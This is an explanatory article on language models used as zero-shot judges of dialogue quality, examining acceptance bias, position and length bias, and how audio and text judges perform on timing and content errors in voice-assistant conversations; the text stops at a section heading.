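# Language models as zero-shot judges of dialogue quality and their bias toward accepting flawed responses

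## What it means for a language model to judge a conversation

A language model judge is a general-purpose language model that rates or compares another system's outputs or conversations. Developers of chatbots and voice assistants use these judges because human raters are slow and expensive, and nobody has found a simple formula that separates good conversations from bad ones. Many judges work *zero-shot*, meaning they are given instructions but no worked examples or task-specific training. Many reliably identify good conversations but also accept a large share of bad ones. This tendency is called *acceptance bias*, and also leniency, agreeableness bias or overrating. Some judges are too harsh instead. Most published tests cover models from 2024 to mid-2026, and their findings may not hold for later models.

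A judge has to evaluate exchanges like this one. A user tells a voice assistant that they need to book a flight to San Francisco for a conference next month, but pauses to think before naming the city. The assistant doesn't wait for the user to finish. It says, "I can certainly help with that. Where would you like to go?" and talks over the user's answer for about two seconds.

The assistant's reply is polite and relevant to the words before the pause, but it fails as conversation because it interrupts the speaker. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness*, scripted the exchange as a training example and labelled it 0 on a scale that has only 0 and 1. They also gave two commercial models a similar exchange to judge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the assistant's entry as "immediate and natural", and OpenAI's GPT-4o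 reported "no notable interruptions". Gemini detected the assistant's quick entry but rated it as a strength, while GPT-4o seems to have missed the interruption.

The problem arises with *full-duplex* assistants, which can listen and speak at the same time, so speech can overlap and be interrupted. The judge may be an audio language model, which takes both sound and text as input, or it may see only a transcript.

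### Why conversations are hard to score

Most moments in a conversation allow many good replies. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests going to see a movie. In the recorded conversation, the other speaker hates the idea and wants to do something active. A chatbot given the same opening agrees and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words and have opposite meanings, so comparing them reveals very little about the quality of the chatbot's reply.

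The quality of a conversation also depends on more than the quality of each reply. In *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had crowd workers rate 124 conversations, some between two people and some between a person and a chatbot. Google's chatbot Meena scored higher than the humans on every quality when workers rated individual replies, with an overall score of 4.19 out of 5 against 3.85. But the humans scored higher on whole conversations, 4.60 to 4.11, and Meena's conversations had less variety and depth. A judge that rated only individual replies would therefore have wrongly ranked Meena above the humans as a conversation partner.

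People also disagree about what makes a conversation good. In *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) measured how much each annotator's overall rating depended on particular qualities, and found that one annotator cared most about naturalness and another about the use of facts. Success over a whole conversation is even harder to define. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on long conversations between strangers, who had reported afterwards how well the conversation went. The best judges could tell the most successful conversations from the least successful about 94% of the time. On more ordinary pairs, every judge was right less than 70% of the time, while always picking the longer conversation was right 61% of the time.

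### From word counts to prompted models

Researchers first borrowed their measures from machine translation and summarisation. Metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a reply shares with a reference reply, so the chatbot's answer about the Turing film scores zero. Liu and colleagues compared these metrics with human ratings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. The best metric reached 0.36 on Twitter conversations, and none did significantly better than chance on technical support chats, although two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95. Later metrics did without the reference reply. USR, which Mehri and Eskenazi published in 2020, uses a language model tuned on dialogue to score qualities such as naturalness, and its scores for single replies correlated with human ratings at 0.42 and 0.48 on two data sets. Their second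 metric of that year, FED, needs no training. Its score is the difference between how likely a chatbot model, DialoGPT, is to answer a reply with praise ("Wow! Very interesting") and how likely it is to answer with a complaint ("That's really boring"). FED reached 0.44 on whole conversations but only 0.21 on single replies. It also barely detected inconsistency, which Mehri and Eskenazi attributed to DialoGPT's training on Reddit, where people rarely remark that someone has contradicted themselves.

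In 2023 researchers began asking language models directly for ratings. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a task description and a criterion, has it write its own evaluation steps, and then has it fill in a form with a score. With GPT-4, these scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings that Mehri and Eskenazi had collected for USR, compared with 0.40 for USR and 0.26 for BLEU. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between two chatbots' answers, about as often as people agreed with each other. This is a strong result about preferences, but it doesn't show that a judge catches errors. In a small test on ten maths questions in the same paper, GPT-4 with the default prompt called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials.

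Zheng and colleagues also describe the two formats that most later work uses. In *pointwise* judging, the judge scores a single conversation, and in *pairwise* judging, it chooses the better of two. Pairwise comparison can pick up finer differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and two long conversations may not fit in a model's input. A more basic limit is that pairwise judging picks a winner even if both assistants talk over their users, whereas pointwise judging can reject both.

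### What can go wrong in an exchange

Chen and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of errors from public recordings and from ten hours of annotated talk between people and three voice systems. It treats each speaker as either speaking or silent at any moment. A *turn* is a stretch of one person's speech, including any silences inside it, which are called *pauses*. A *gap* is the silence between the end of one person's turn and the start of the other's, and an *overlap* is any period when both speak at once. Whether a silence is a pause or a gap depends on who speaks next, which an assistant can't know while the silence lasts. A judge with the full recording has an easier task because it can check who spoke next.

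When two speakers overlap, the interruption has succeeded if the first speaker stops and the second continues. If the first speaker keeps going, the overlap was either a failed interruption or a *backchannel*, a short signal of listening such as "uh-huh" that isn't an attempt to take the turn.

Content errors are classed as incoherence, meaning that the assistant's reply doesn't follow from the earlier conversation or is irrelevant to it. One kind has its own name, *interruption amnesia*, because voice assistants are especially prone to losing track of the conversation after an interruption. In an example scripted by Chen and colleagues, a user wants to spend three days in Barcelona and then four in Madrid, but the assistant starts with hotels in Madrid. The user interrupts to correct the order. The assistant says it understands, then promises smooth museum access in Madrid "during the opening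 days". A judge that checked only for politeness and topic would miss this error, because catching it requires comparing the reply with the user's correction.

Errors of timing are about when the assistant speaks or stops speaking.

| Timing error | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate barge-in | Takes a pause for the end of the turn and starts talking over the user | The flight to San Francisco |
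| Overly deferential ceding | Takes a backchannel for an interruption and gives up its turn | A user says "Okay" during an explanation of refunds; the assistant breaks off with "Oh, sorry. Go ahead." |
| Delayed turn transition | Leaves too long a gap before replying | Four seconds of silence before a reply about what to pack for a hike |
| Ignored interruption | Keeps talking although the user clearly wants the turn | A user breaks in to say they are vegan; the assistant carries on about the restaurant's wine list and patio |

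Chen and colleagues give an exchange a 1 only if both its content and its timing are acceptable, and a 0 otherwise. They justify this strict rule by arguing that people label more consistently when they have two options, and that users who meet a bad failure of either kind just call the conversation bad. However, an awkward silence and a refusal to stop talking both get a 0, so the score alone doesn't show whether the words or the timing went wrong.

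### Silence and overlap depend on intent

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) argue in *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* that a judge can't assess the timing of a response by measuring time alone, because the right moment to speak depends on what the other person is doing with their turn. They collected 9,728 moments from conversations, most of them from public recordings, and had annotators label the speaker's intent at each one. The speaker might want an answer now, invite reflection, ask a rhetorical question, keep the turn while thinking, invite the listener to chime in, or abandon the turn.

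Human timing differs between these cases. People replied within one second in 78% of the moments when the speaker wanted an answer, but in only 12% of those that invited reflection and 7% of the rhetorical ones. Annotators judged silence acceptable after 5% of direct requests for an answer, compared with 90% of the moments when the speaker was still holding the floor. Overlap also depends on the case. When a speaker invited a backchannel, 63% of human backchannels began while that speaker was still talking. In the flight example, an "mm-hm" would have been polite at the moment when the assistant interrupted.

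A judge therefore has to infer the speaker's intent before it can call a silence or an overlap a flaw. In 38% of the moments that Shamsaie and Modarressi studied, the conversation up to that point left the intent ambiguous. Knowing the speaker's habits from other conversations, such as how long they usually pause, resolved more than half of these cases. Their scoring method, which takes intent into account, also tracked human judgements of timing much better than fixed time windows did (a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.46). Annotators agreed well but not completely on the intent labels, and the final labels give 30% of the weight to a language model's output, which could contain the same errors as the judges under test.

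This affects how far we can trust the labels in any test of timing. Chen and colleagues suggest scripting a late reply with a silence of two to five seconds. Four seconds is clearly too long before a comment on hiking gear. But in Shamsaie and Modarressi's data, the median human reply to a turn that invites reflection comes after 1.9 seconds, so a two-second silence there could be normal. A judge that accepted such a reply would be marked wrong, even though its judgement of the conversation was arguably correct.

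### Comparing verdicts with the truth

Assuming the labels are correct, a *flawed exchange* is a stretch of conversation that human annotators have labeled as containing an error of content or timing, or that was built to contain one. Comparing the judge's verdict with the label gives four possible outcomes.

| | The exchange is sound | The exchange is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | True positive | False acceptance |
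| **Judge rejects** | False rejection | True negative |

The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of sound exchanges that the judge accepts. The *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of flawed exchanges that it rejects, and the false acceptance rate is 1 minus the TNR. Suppose a judge sees 60 sound exchanges and 40 flawed ones, roughly the mix in Chen and colleagues' synthetic data. If it accepts 57 of the sound exchanges and 28 of the flawed ones, its TPR is 95% and its TNR is 30%, so its false acceptance rate is 70%. Its overall accuracy is 69%, a mediocre figure that doesn't show how often it accepts flawed exchanges.

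Accuracy can hide acceptance bias when flaws are rare. A judge that accepts everything would score 95% on a collection where 95 of 100 exchanges are sound, yet its TNR would be zero. A low TNR alone doesn't prove acceptance bias, because a judge that decides by coin toss favors neither verdict and has a TNR and TPR of 50%. A judge with acceptance bias has a high TPR and a low TNR, while an overly strict judge has the reverse.

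Papers differ in which class they call "positive". In the rates above, positive means acceptable. In work on defect detection, it often means defective, so a "false positive" is a sound conversation that the system has flagged. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (Jia, Komma and colleagues, 2024) avoids the ambiguity by reporting results for each class separately. It counts a conversation as a defect if people rated it 3 or lower out of 5. Its recall for the defect class is the TNR, and its recall for the non-defect class is the TPR. On one public data set, the small open model Falcon-7b-instruct, working zero-shot, had a recall of 0.39 for defects and 0.74 for the rest, which means that it accepted 61% of the defective conversations and 74% of the sound ones. Its *precision* for defects, the share of flagged conversations that really were defective, was 0.71. That figure is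 fairly high partly because 62% of the conversations in the data set were defective.

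## How a zero-shot judge turns a conversation into a verdict

To use a language model as a judge, developers convert the recorded conversation into input the model accepts, add instructions, sometimes ask for written reasoning, and then extract a score or label from the text the model produces. Each step can lose information that would reveal a flaw.

The benchmark *INSTRUCT-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests whether full-duplex voice systems follow instructions about when to speak. In one example, a user asks Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, how to start a character sketch. About three seconds into the answer, the user says "wait" twice. Gemini stops, apologises and asks what's up. Tang and colleagues had instructed Gemini to acknowledge such interruptions immediately, and they used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether it had.

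### Preparing the input

Tang and colleagues recorded the user and Gemini on separate channels with a shared clock. Speech recognition software transcribed each channel, and an alignment model found when each word started and ended. They merged the two streams into one transcript that marks every overlap. In the example, the user's first "wait" starts at 13.68 seconds and Gemini's last word before stopping, "shapes", ends at 14.00, so Gemini stopped within about a third of a second. A plain transcript would contain the same words but wouldn't show whether Gemini stopped at once or kept talking for another five seconds.

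| Input | What it contains | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Words, in order, with the speaker of each turn | Timing, overlap and tone, plus any words that the recogniser got wrong |
| Timestamped transcript | The same, with start and end times | Tone, plus any words or times that the software got wrong |
| Mixed audio | Both voices on one track | Who said what during an overlap |
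| Stereo audio | One voice per channel | The separation, if the software merges the channels before the model processes them |

Speech recognition errors can change a judge's verdict. Tang and colleagues traced most of their judge's mistakes to faulty transcripts and misread instructions. Züfle and colleagues asked text judges which of two phone-style calls had gone better, using transcripts from two speech recognisers. One judge, the small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, was right about 73% of the time with one recogniser and about 56% with the other.

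Audio input avoids these errors, but a model that accepts sound may pick up little beyond the words. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio compare pairs of short recordings. It identified the faster speech in 46.9% of pairs and correctly judged whether two pronunciations of a word matched in 46.0%. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 77.8% and 69.5%. Yet when the researchers added noise almost as loud as the speech, 73% to 93% of the model's verdicts on content stayed the same, depending on the verdict. They suspect that training has optimised such models to extract words. A model that can't tell which of two clips is faster may also struggle to notice that a pause is too long, although this experiment didn't test pauses.

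Adding a correct transcript to the audio raised accuracy on pronunciation to 63.0% but lowered it on speed to 39.1%. Joining the two clips into one recording, instead of uploading them separately, raised accuracy to 66.0% on pronunciation and 54.2% on speed. The sound was the same either way, so accuracy depends partly on how developers package the clips.

Splitting long conversations into pieces also loses information. Züfle and colleagues studied conversations between strangers from a collection called CANDOR, which last 34 minutes on average. Two of them together are too long for many models, so for pairwise judging the researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows, had the judge compare the snippets, and picked the conversation that won more of these comparisons. A judge working this way can't detect that a speaker has contradicted something said ten minutes earlier.

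### Instructions and written reasoning

The instructions determine what counts as a flaw. In one prompt from Jia and colleagues, a conversation scores 3 out of 5 if the user achieves at least one goal and gives no negative feedback. It scores 5 if every turn helps, the user reaches the goal without unnecessary steps, and the user expresses no dissatisfaction. An assistant that talked over a patient user could still get a 5.

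The prompt in the sketching example is much more specific. Claude received the rule about interruptions, the timestamped transcript, and a reference conversation showing the expected behaviour. It then worked through five steps: checking that the assistant had responded, splitting the instruction into separate rules, listing the events in order, checking each rule, and giving a verdict. It found that Gemini's overlap with the user fell within a two-second allowance, classified the apology as an immediate acknowledgement, and passed the exchange.

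However, the apology came about 2.5 seconds after the user's second "wait". The transcript contains both times, but Claude's reasoning doesn't include the gap between them. The verdict may still be fair, because Gemini did stop talking almost at once. But the example shows that a judge can reason at length about a transcript with the relevant timing and still leave out the one interval that might count against the assistant.

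The order of reasoning and rating also matters, at least for weak models. A language model writes one word at a time, so an explanation that follows a score can't influence it. Jia and colleagues tested both orders on Amazon's internal data with Falcon-7b-instruct. When the model gave its rating first, it rejected nearly everything, including 99% of the sound conversations, and its reasons didn't always match its scores. When it wrote an analysis first, it accepted 39% of the sound conversations and still rejected 86% of the defective ones. This was an improvement, but the model was still a poor judge and tended to be too strict.

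### Scores, labels and parsing

A model's uncertainty can disappear when it writes down a single score. Before writing a rating, the model assigns a probability to each possible one. Jia and colleagues describe a way to keep this information by averaging the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If rating *r*ᵢ has probability *p*ᵢ, the final score is

*r* = Σ *r*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability to a score of 5 and 45% to a score of 2. It will usually write "5", which looks like a confident endorsement, but the weighted average is 3.65. Asking the model repeatedly also recovers some of the uncertainty. In *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses for each recording and combined the verdicts.

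The choice of scale can shift the scores too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate how toxic a sentence was, then converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the original scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The judges overrated toxicity most on a scale from −3 to 3, probably because zero suggests "neutral" rather than the middle of the range.

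Finally, a program has to find the verdict in the model's output, either by searching for a number or by reading a fixed format such as JSON. This sometimes fails. Züfle and colleagues left out one audio model, Audio Flamingo, because they couldn't reliably extract scores from its responses. When parsing succeeds, the program usually discards everything except the verdict. In the sketching example, it keeps only the word "adhere" and drops any mention of the delay before the apology.

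### Rating whole conversations

Züfle and colleagues used this kind of pipeline to have the four models rate 1,636 CANDOR conversations from 0 to 10. They combined the participants' survey answers into a success score for each conversation and compared the models' ratings with those scores. Phi-4-Multimodal, working from audio, had the highest rank correlation, at 0.32. Qwen3.5-27B, working from transcripts, reached 0.28. Audio wasn't consistently better than transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B reached 0.24 from transcripts but only 0.09 from audio.

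These figures somewhat overstate the judges' performance, because they come from the best of several prompts for each model. But the task is also hard. The researchers classed 1,510 of the conversations as moderately successful, which leaves few clear differences to detect, and some of what made a conversation enjoyable may not be audible. The low correlations show that the judges were poor at predicting how participants felt, but they don't show how many specific flaws the judges missed.

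Picking the longer conversation, without considering its content, was right 83.2% of the time on the easy pairs, which set a conversation from the most successful group against one from the least successful. The best judges were right 94% of the time.

Some judges did much worse when shown both conversations at once. Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B picked whichever conversation came first about 90% of the time, a tendency called *position bias*. Züfle and colleagues showed these pairs in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first would be right exactly half the time. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B ranked 94.3% of the pairs correctly when it scored transcripts separately, but only 55.0% when it compared them directly. It could evidently tell the conversations apart, but its pairwise results didn't reflect that. Qwen3.5-27B did about equally well both ways, at 90.3% and 91.0%.

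Manakul and colleagues found weaker position bias in commercial models judging short spoken answers. When judging content, GPT-4o-Audio gave the same verdict in both orders for 89.8% of pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for 87.4%. But when GPT-4o-Audio judged which of two clips was faster, it chose the second clip in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. The bias also grew as the clips became closer in quality, which suggests that position decides the verdict when the model can't detect a difference. Pairwise judging was still more reliable than pointwise judging in these tests. The CANDOR results suggest the opposite for two of the models, probably in part because the conversations are so long.

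### Judging calls with a task to complete

Züfle and colleagues collected the Voice Arena Goal Dataset of 200 calls. In each call, a person tried to book a flight for two people or reschedule one passenger, speaking either to a human agent or to an AI system from Google, xAI, OpenAI or Inworld. Raters then compared calls about the same task and chose which agent handled it better and which sounded more human.

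On task success, raters agreed with one another 84.2% of the time. A rule that always chose the shorter call matched their choices 65.0% of the time, and no judge beat it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B came closest, averaging 64.7% across the two speech recognisers. Qwen3-Omni-30B, working from audio, matched the raters on only 38.4% of pairs, worse than random guessing.

Longer conversations were better in CANDOR, but here shorter ones were. People who enjoy talking to a stranger may keep going, whereas a caller who wants a flight changed usually wants to finish quickly. A judge that favours length would therefore do well on CANDOR and badly here. This bias is common. Every audio judge that Manakul and colleagues tested tended to pick the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equally good.

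Judges did slightly better at deciding which agent sounded more human. Using audio, Phi-4-Multimodal matched the raters on 67.2% of pairs, compared with 60.4% for the "shorter is better" rule and 86.7% agreement among people. Using transcripts, it matched them on only 52.9%, so the audio clearly contained useful information for this task that the transcripts left out.

### Which design choices matter

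Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared 60 judges to find out which design choices affect the verdict. They combined ten models with three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. Each judge was given the correct answers and marked the same 600 responses to difficult exam questions. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%.

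The judges' mistakes varied much more. The study defines *leniency* as the share of a judge's errors that are false acceptances. This differs from the false acceptance rate. For example, a judge that made only two errors in 600 verdicts, both false acceptances, would have a leniency of 100%. The table shows the results for each prompt across all models and both effort settings. The last two columns give approximate counts out of 12,000 verdicts per prompt, calculated from the error totals and leniency figures.

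| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instruction | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| More detail and 4 examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Full guidelines and 14 examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

The most detailed prompt cut leniency by 28.9 percentage points, but it didn't make the judges more accurate. It prevented about 80 false acceptances and added about 150 false rejections. The prompt's wording may explain part of this, since under its guidelines a single critical error makes the whole answer false. Only the minimal prompt is strictly zero-shot, because the two longer ones include examples.

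Raising reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed accuracy (96.4% to 96.5%) or leniency (66.9% to 69.2%). This is compatible with the finding that Falcon-7b-instruct did better when it analysed a conversation before rating it, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested much stronger models, all of which reason before they answer, on questions where they could check an answer key.

The choice of model mattered most. False acceptances made up 97.2% of the errors of Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was 94.1% accurate, but only 41.1% of those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which was 95.6% accurate. Another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote all 600 answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favoured answers from its own family.

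The high accuracy figures need some caution because, for 553 of the answers, the "correct" verdict was the one that at least 90% of the judges had given. An error that nearly all of them shared would count as a success. The researchers settled the remaining 47 by hand. Average accuracy on those 47 was 64.4%, and 78.2% of the errors were false acceptances. Conversations don't come with an answer key, so these disputed cases may better show how judges behave when evaluating conversations.

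Changing the judge model can also reverse the direction of error on speech. Chiang and colleagues had people and models rate whether one-minute role-play dialogues sounded like real people talking, with 0 for unlikely and 1 for likely. For dialogues by a voice model called Step-Audio, human ratings averaged 0.25, while GPT-4o-Audio gave 0.73 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.01. GPT-4o-Audio was far too lenient and Gemini too harsh, although both had the same recordings and instructions. On a separate task, judging how well voice models followed instructions about tone, pace and emphasis, Gemini's ratings correlated with those of individual people at 0.64, slightly above the 0.60 between people, while GPT-4o-Audio's correlated at only 0.36.

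### Asking narrower questions

Judges do much better when people have already decided what to look for. *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) tested voice assistants on 452 conversations in which users changed their minds, set conditions or expected the assistant to remember details. For each conversation, people wrote several yes/no criteria for the final reply (1,712 in total), such as whether it avoids mentioning leather products. A reply passed only if it met every criterion that applied.

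Six text models applied these criteria almost as people did. Their agreement with human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.77 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.87 for OpenAI's o4-mini. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. But people had already done the hardest part, which was identifying the mistake to ask about. They wrote the criteria after watching a model fail in that same conversation. The results don't show whether a judge would notice a flaw that nobody had described. The judges also read only the text of each reply, so they couldn't detect a wrong tone of voice or a badly timed response.

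Tang and colleagues tested narrow questions about timing and checked 180 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts by hand. They found that the voice systems had followed their instructions in 64 cases and failed in 116. Claude wrongly rejected 13 of the 64 successes and wrongly accepted 7 of the 116 failures, for a true positive rate of 80% and a true negative rate of 94%. It erred more toward rejection, the opposite of acceptance bias.

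The totals hide large differences between the instructions.

| What the voice system had to do | Successes wrongly rejected | Failures wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent while the user speaks | 1 of 14 | 0 of 16 |
| Interrupt when a specified trigger occurs | 2 of 4 | 1 of 26 |
| Give backchannels while the user speaks | 2 of 3 | 1 of 27 |
| Acknowledge an interruption and adapt | 7 of 21 | 1 of 39 |
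| Keep talking through a user's backchannel | 1 of 22 | 4 of 8 |

More than half of Claude's false acceptances were cases where the system should have kept talking when the user said something like "mm-hmm". Claude accepted four of the eight failures of this kind, but eight cases are too few for a reliable rate. It also accepted 3 of the 11 failures by Gemini, the best system in the benchmark, compared with 4 of the 105 failures by the other five. Some of the weaker systems almost never produced a backchannel when told to, and a judge can easily detect a missing backchannel. The high TNR may therefore fall as voice systems improve and their failures become less obvious.

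Developers can also narrow the question by splitting one judgement into parts. Manakul and colleagues gave the same model three separate prompts, one for the content of a spoken reply, one for its tone and expression, and one for the clarity and fluency of the speech. Each prompt produced a vote for one of two replies or for a tie, and the majority decided. The researchers used these votes to rank 13 voice systems and compared the result with a ranking based on human preferences. Splitting the judgement raised the rank correlation from 0.85 to 0.91 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.73 to 0.80 with GPT-4o-Audio.

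These correlations describe rankings of whole systems, where errors on individual replies can cancel out. Majority voting can also hide a serious flaw. If a reply ignores the user's correction but beats its rival on tone and clarity, it wins by two votes to one. That reply would fail under Chen and colleagues' rule, which requires both the content and the timing of an exchange to be acceptable. Their rule also covers interruptions and late replies, which the three prompts don't cover.

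## Flaws that judges accept in spoken conversations

Chen and colleagues had eight audio language models from 2024 and 2025 listen to spoken exchanges and give each exchange a single score of 0 or 1 for its words and timing together. In one small test, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted most of the flawed exchanges. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught many more flaws, but it also seems to have rejected quite a few unflawed conversations between people.

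### The task and the test sets

Each recording has one speaker per channel. The judge is prompted to look for extended overlaps and long pauses, with "more than 3s" as an example of a long pause, and to treat small pauses and brief overlaps as acceptable. It first analyses the content, then the timing, and then writes its score.

| Test set | Exchanges | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 273 | Scripts by language models, read by synthetic voices |
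| Synthetic, new source | 233 | The same method, starting from chatbot conversations on Chatbot Arena |
| Error types | 40 | A sample from the first set, which the researchers sorted by hand |
| Human–human | 53 | Meta's Seamless Interaction recordings |
| Human–machine | 44 | People talking to GPT-4o, Gemini Live or the Chinese assistant Doubao |

The next table shows how often each judge was right. The error-type test has four possible answers and the others have two.

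| Judge | Synthetic | New source | Error types | Human–human | Human–machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7% | 67.8% | 67.5% | 66.0% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 64.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | 57.1% | 37.5% | 92.5% | 68.2% |
| Kimi-Audio | 44.3% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 77.4% | 43.2% |
| Audio-Reasoner | 30.0% | 32.6% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 59.1% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 29.7% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 66.0% | 43.2% |
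| Qwen2-Audio | 24.5% | 9.4% | 30.0% | 45.3% | 36.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.3% | 8.6% | 25.0% | 49.1% | 52.3% |

About 60% of the synthetic exchanges are acceptable. If the test sets have the same mix, a judge that accepted everything would score about 60% on the first two. Only the Gemini models score higher than that.

GPT-4o fell slightly short of it, so it can't simply have accepted everything there. It must have failed to accept some sound exchanges too.

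### Which errors GPT-4o accepted

In the error-type test, the judge labeled each of 40 exchanges as "correct" or as one of three kinds of error: a content error, the assistant reacting too readily (barging in or giving way to a backchannel), or the assistant reacting too slowly (replying late or ignoring an interruption). GPT-4o chose the right label for 15 exchanges, Gemini 2.5 Flash for 18 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 27.

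Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o labelled most of the errors as correct interactions. In a rough reconstruction that assumes ten exchanges in each of the four groups, their published scores fit a judge that accepted all ten sound exchanges and 24 of the 30 flawed ones. That would be a severe acceptance bias, with a TPR of 100% and a TNR of 20%.

On the same assumption, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right error label to at least 17 of the 30 flawed exchanges, so it accepted at most 13. Thirty exchanges are too few to estimate rates precisely, but enough to show a large difference between the two judges.

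### Two ways to miss an interruption

In the flight-booking example, the user speaks until 8.5 seconds, but the assistant starts speaking at 6.1 and finishes at 9.3. They overlap for 2.4 seconds, three quarters of the assistant's reply.

To catch this, a judge has to detect that the voices overlap, recognise that the user had paused but wasn't finished, and conclude that the assistant shouldn't have spoken. Both commercial models judged a similar exchange. GPT-4o called the conversation "smooth", so it apparently failed at the first step. Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed the quick entry but called it natural, so it failed at a later step.

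Chen and colleagues call GPT-4o's mistake a failure of perception and Gemini's a failure of reasoning. This is a reasonable reading of the two models' written explanations, but those explanations cover a single exchange and may not reflect how the models reached their scores.

The researchers also had human experts rate the models' explanations of 40 exchanges, half of them synthetic, without knowing which model had written each one. The experts scored how well each explanation matched one written in advance, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.95 and GPT-4o averaged 2.50. The experts also picked the best of three explanations, with the third coming from the model that Chen and colleagues had trained. They chose Gemini's 40% of the time and GPT-4o's 5% of the time. Gemini's error in the barge-in case therefore seems atypical of its explanations, while GPT-4o's poor explanation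 seems typical.

### How GPT-4o scored 92% on human conversations

GPT-4o's best result, 92.5% on conversations between people, is consistent with a bias toward accepting flawed responses, because this set contains very few flaws. Chen and colleagues describe the human recordings as highly imbalanced, since most of the conversations are fluent.

The *macro-F1* score exposes the problem. For each class, F1 combines how many of its members the judge found with how many of the judge's labels for that class were right:

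F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + errors).

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. With only two classes, every error counts against both scores.

GPT-4o judged 49 of the 53 recordings correctly, and its macro-F1 was 0.647. That score is possible only if the 49 were 48 sound exchanges that it accepted and one flawed exchange that it rejected. Its F1 is then 96/100 = 0.96 for sound exchanges and 2/6 = 0.33 for flawed ones, which average 0.647.

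Between three and five of the recordings were flawed. The model that Chen and colleagues trained caught three, according to its own scores, while GPT-4o caught one and made only four errors, so it missed at most four. GPT-4o's TNR was therefore between 20% and 33%. A judge that accepted all 53 recordings without listening would have been right on 48 to 50 of them, or 91% to 94%, and GPT-4o's accuracy of 92.5% falls within that range.

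Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly made the opposite error on this set, failing to accept good conversations. It got 18 recordings wrong, and at most five of those can be flawed conversations that it accepted, so it failed to accept at least 13 of the roughly 49 good ones, or more than a quarter. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to accept at least seven. In some of these cases the scoring program may have been unable to read the judge's answer, but otherwise both judges were too strict with ordinary human talk. The exact split can't be recovered, because no whole number of recordings produces the macro-F1 scores that Chen and colleagues give for these two models.

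GPT-4o had far higher accuracy than Gemini 2.5 Pro on human conversations, but it found only one flaw. Ranking the models by accuracy is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to find flaws.

### Conversations between people and machines

The human–machine recordings are a better test of error detection because they contain more errors. Chen and colleagues asked seven fluent English speakers to provoke failures in voice assistants and aim for about as many bad exchanges as good ones. The speakers were student volunteers, according to the *Responsible NLP Checklist* by Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026).

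In one logged session, a user asks for a chocolate cake recipe and then interrupts to ask about the frosting. The assistant starts to explain buttercream. When the user says "Ok", the assistant stops mid-sentence and offers to help with any other questions. The user logged this as an error, because the "Ok" only meant they were listening.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were each right on 30 of the 44 recordings, or 68%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 27. Guessing would get about 22. The trained model got 34, only four more than the best zero-shot judges. With so few recordings, the margin of error around a score of 68% is about 14 percentage points either way, so these results can't establish which commercial model is better.

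They also can't show whether the judges leaned toward accepting or rejecting exchanges. The table gives identical macro-F1 and accuracy for five of the nine models, but for two of those, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the standard macro-F1 formula can't produce a match. The column may contain a different kind of F1 score, one that always equals accuracy and so gives no information about the balance of errors. GPT-4o is another of the five, with 0.6818 for both. If that figure is a standard macro-F1, GPT-4o judged 15 sound and 15 flawed exchanges correctly and had little or no acceptance bias.

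GPT-4o and the Gemini models also judged some conversations with voice assistants from their own model families, and the results aren't broken down by assistant.

### Why one model scored 7%

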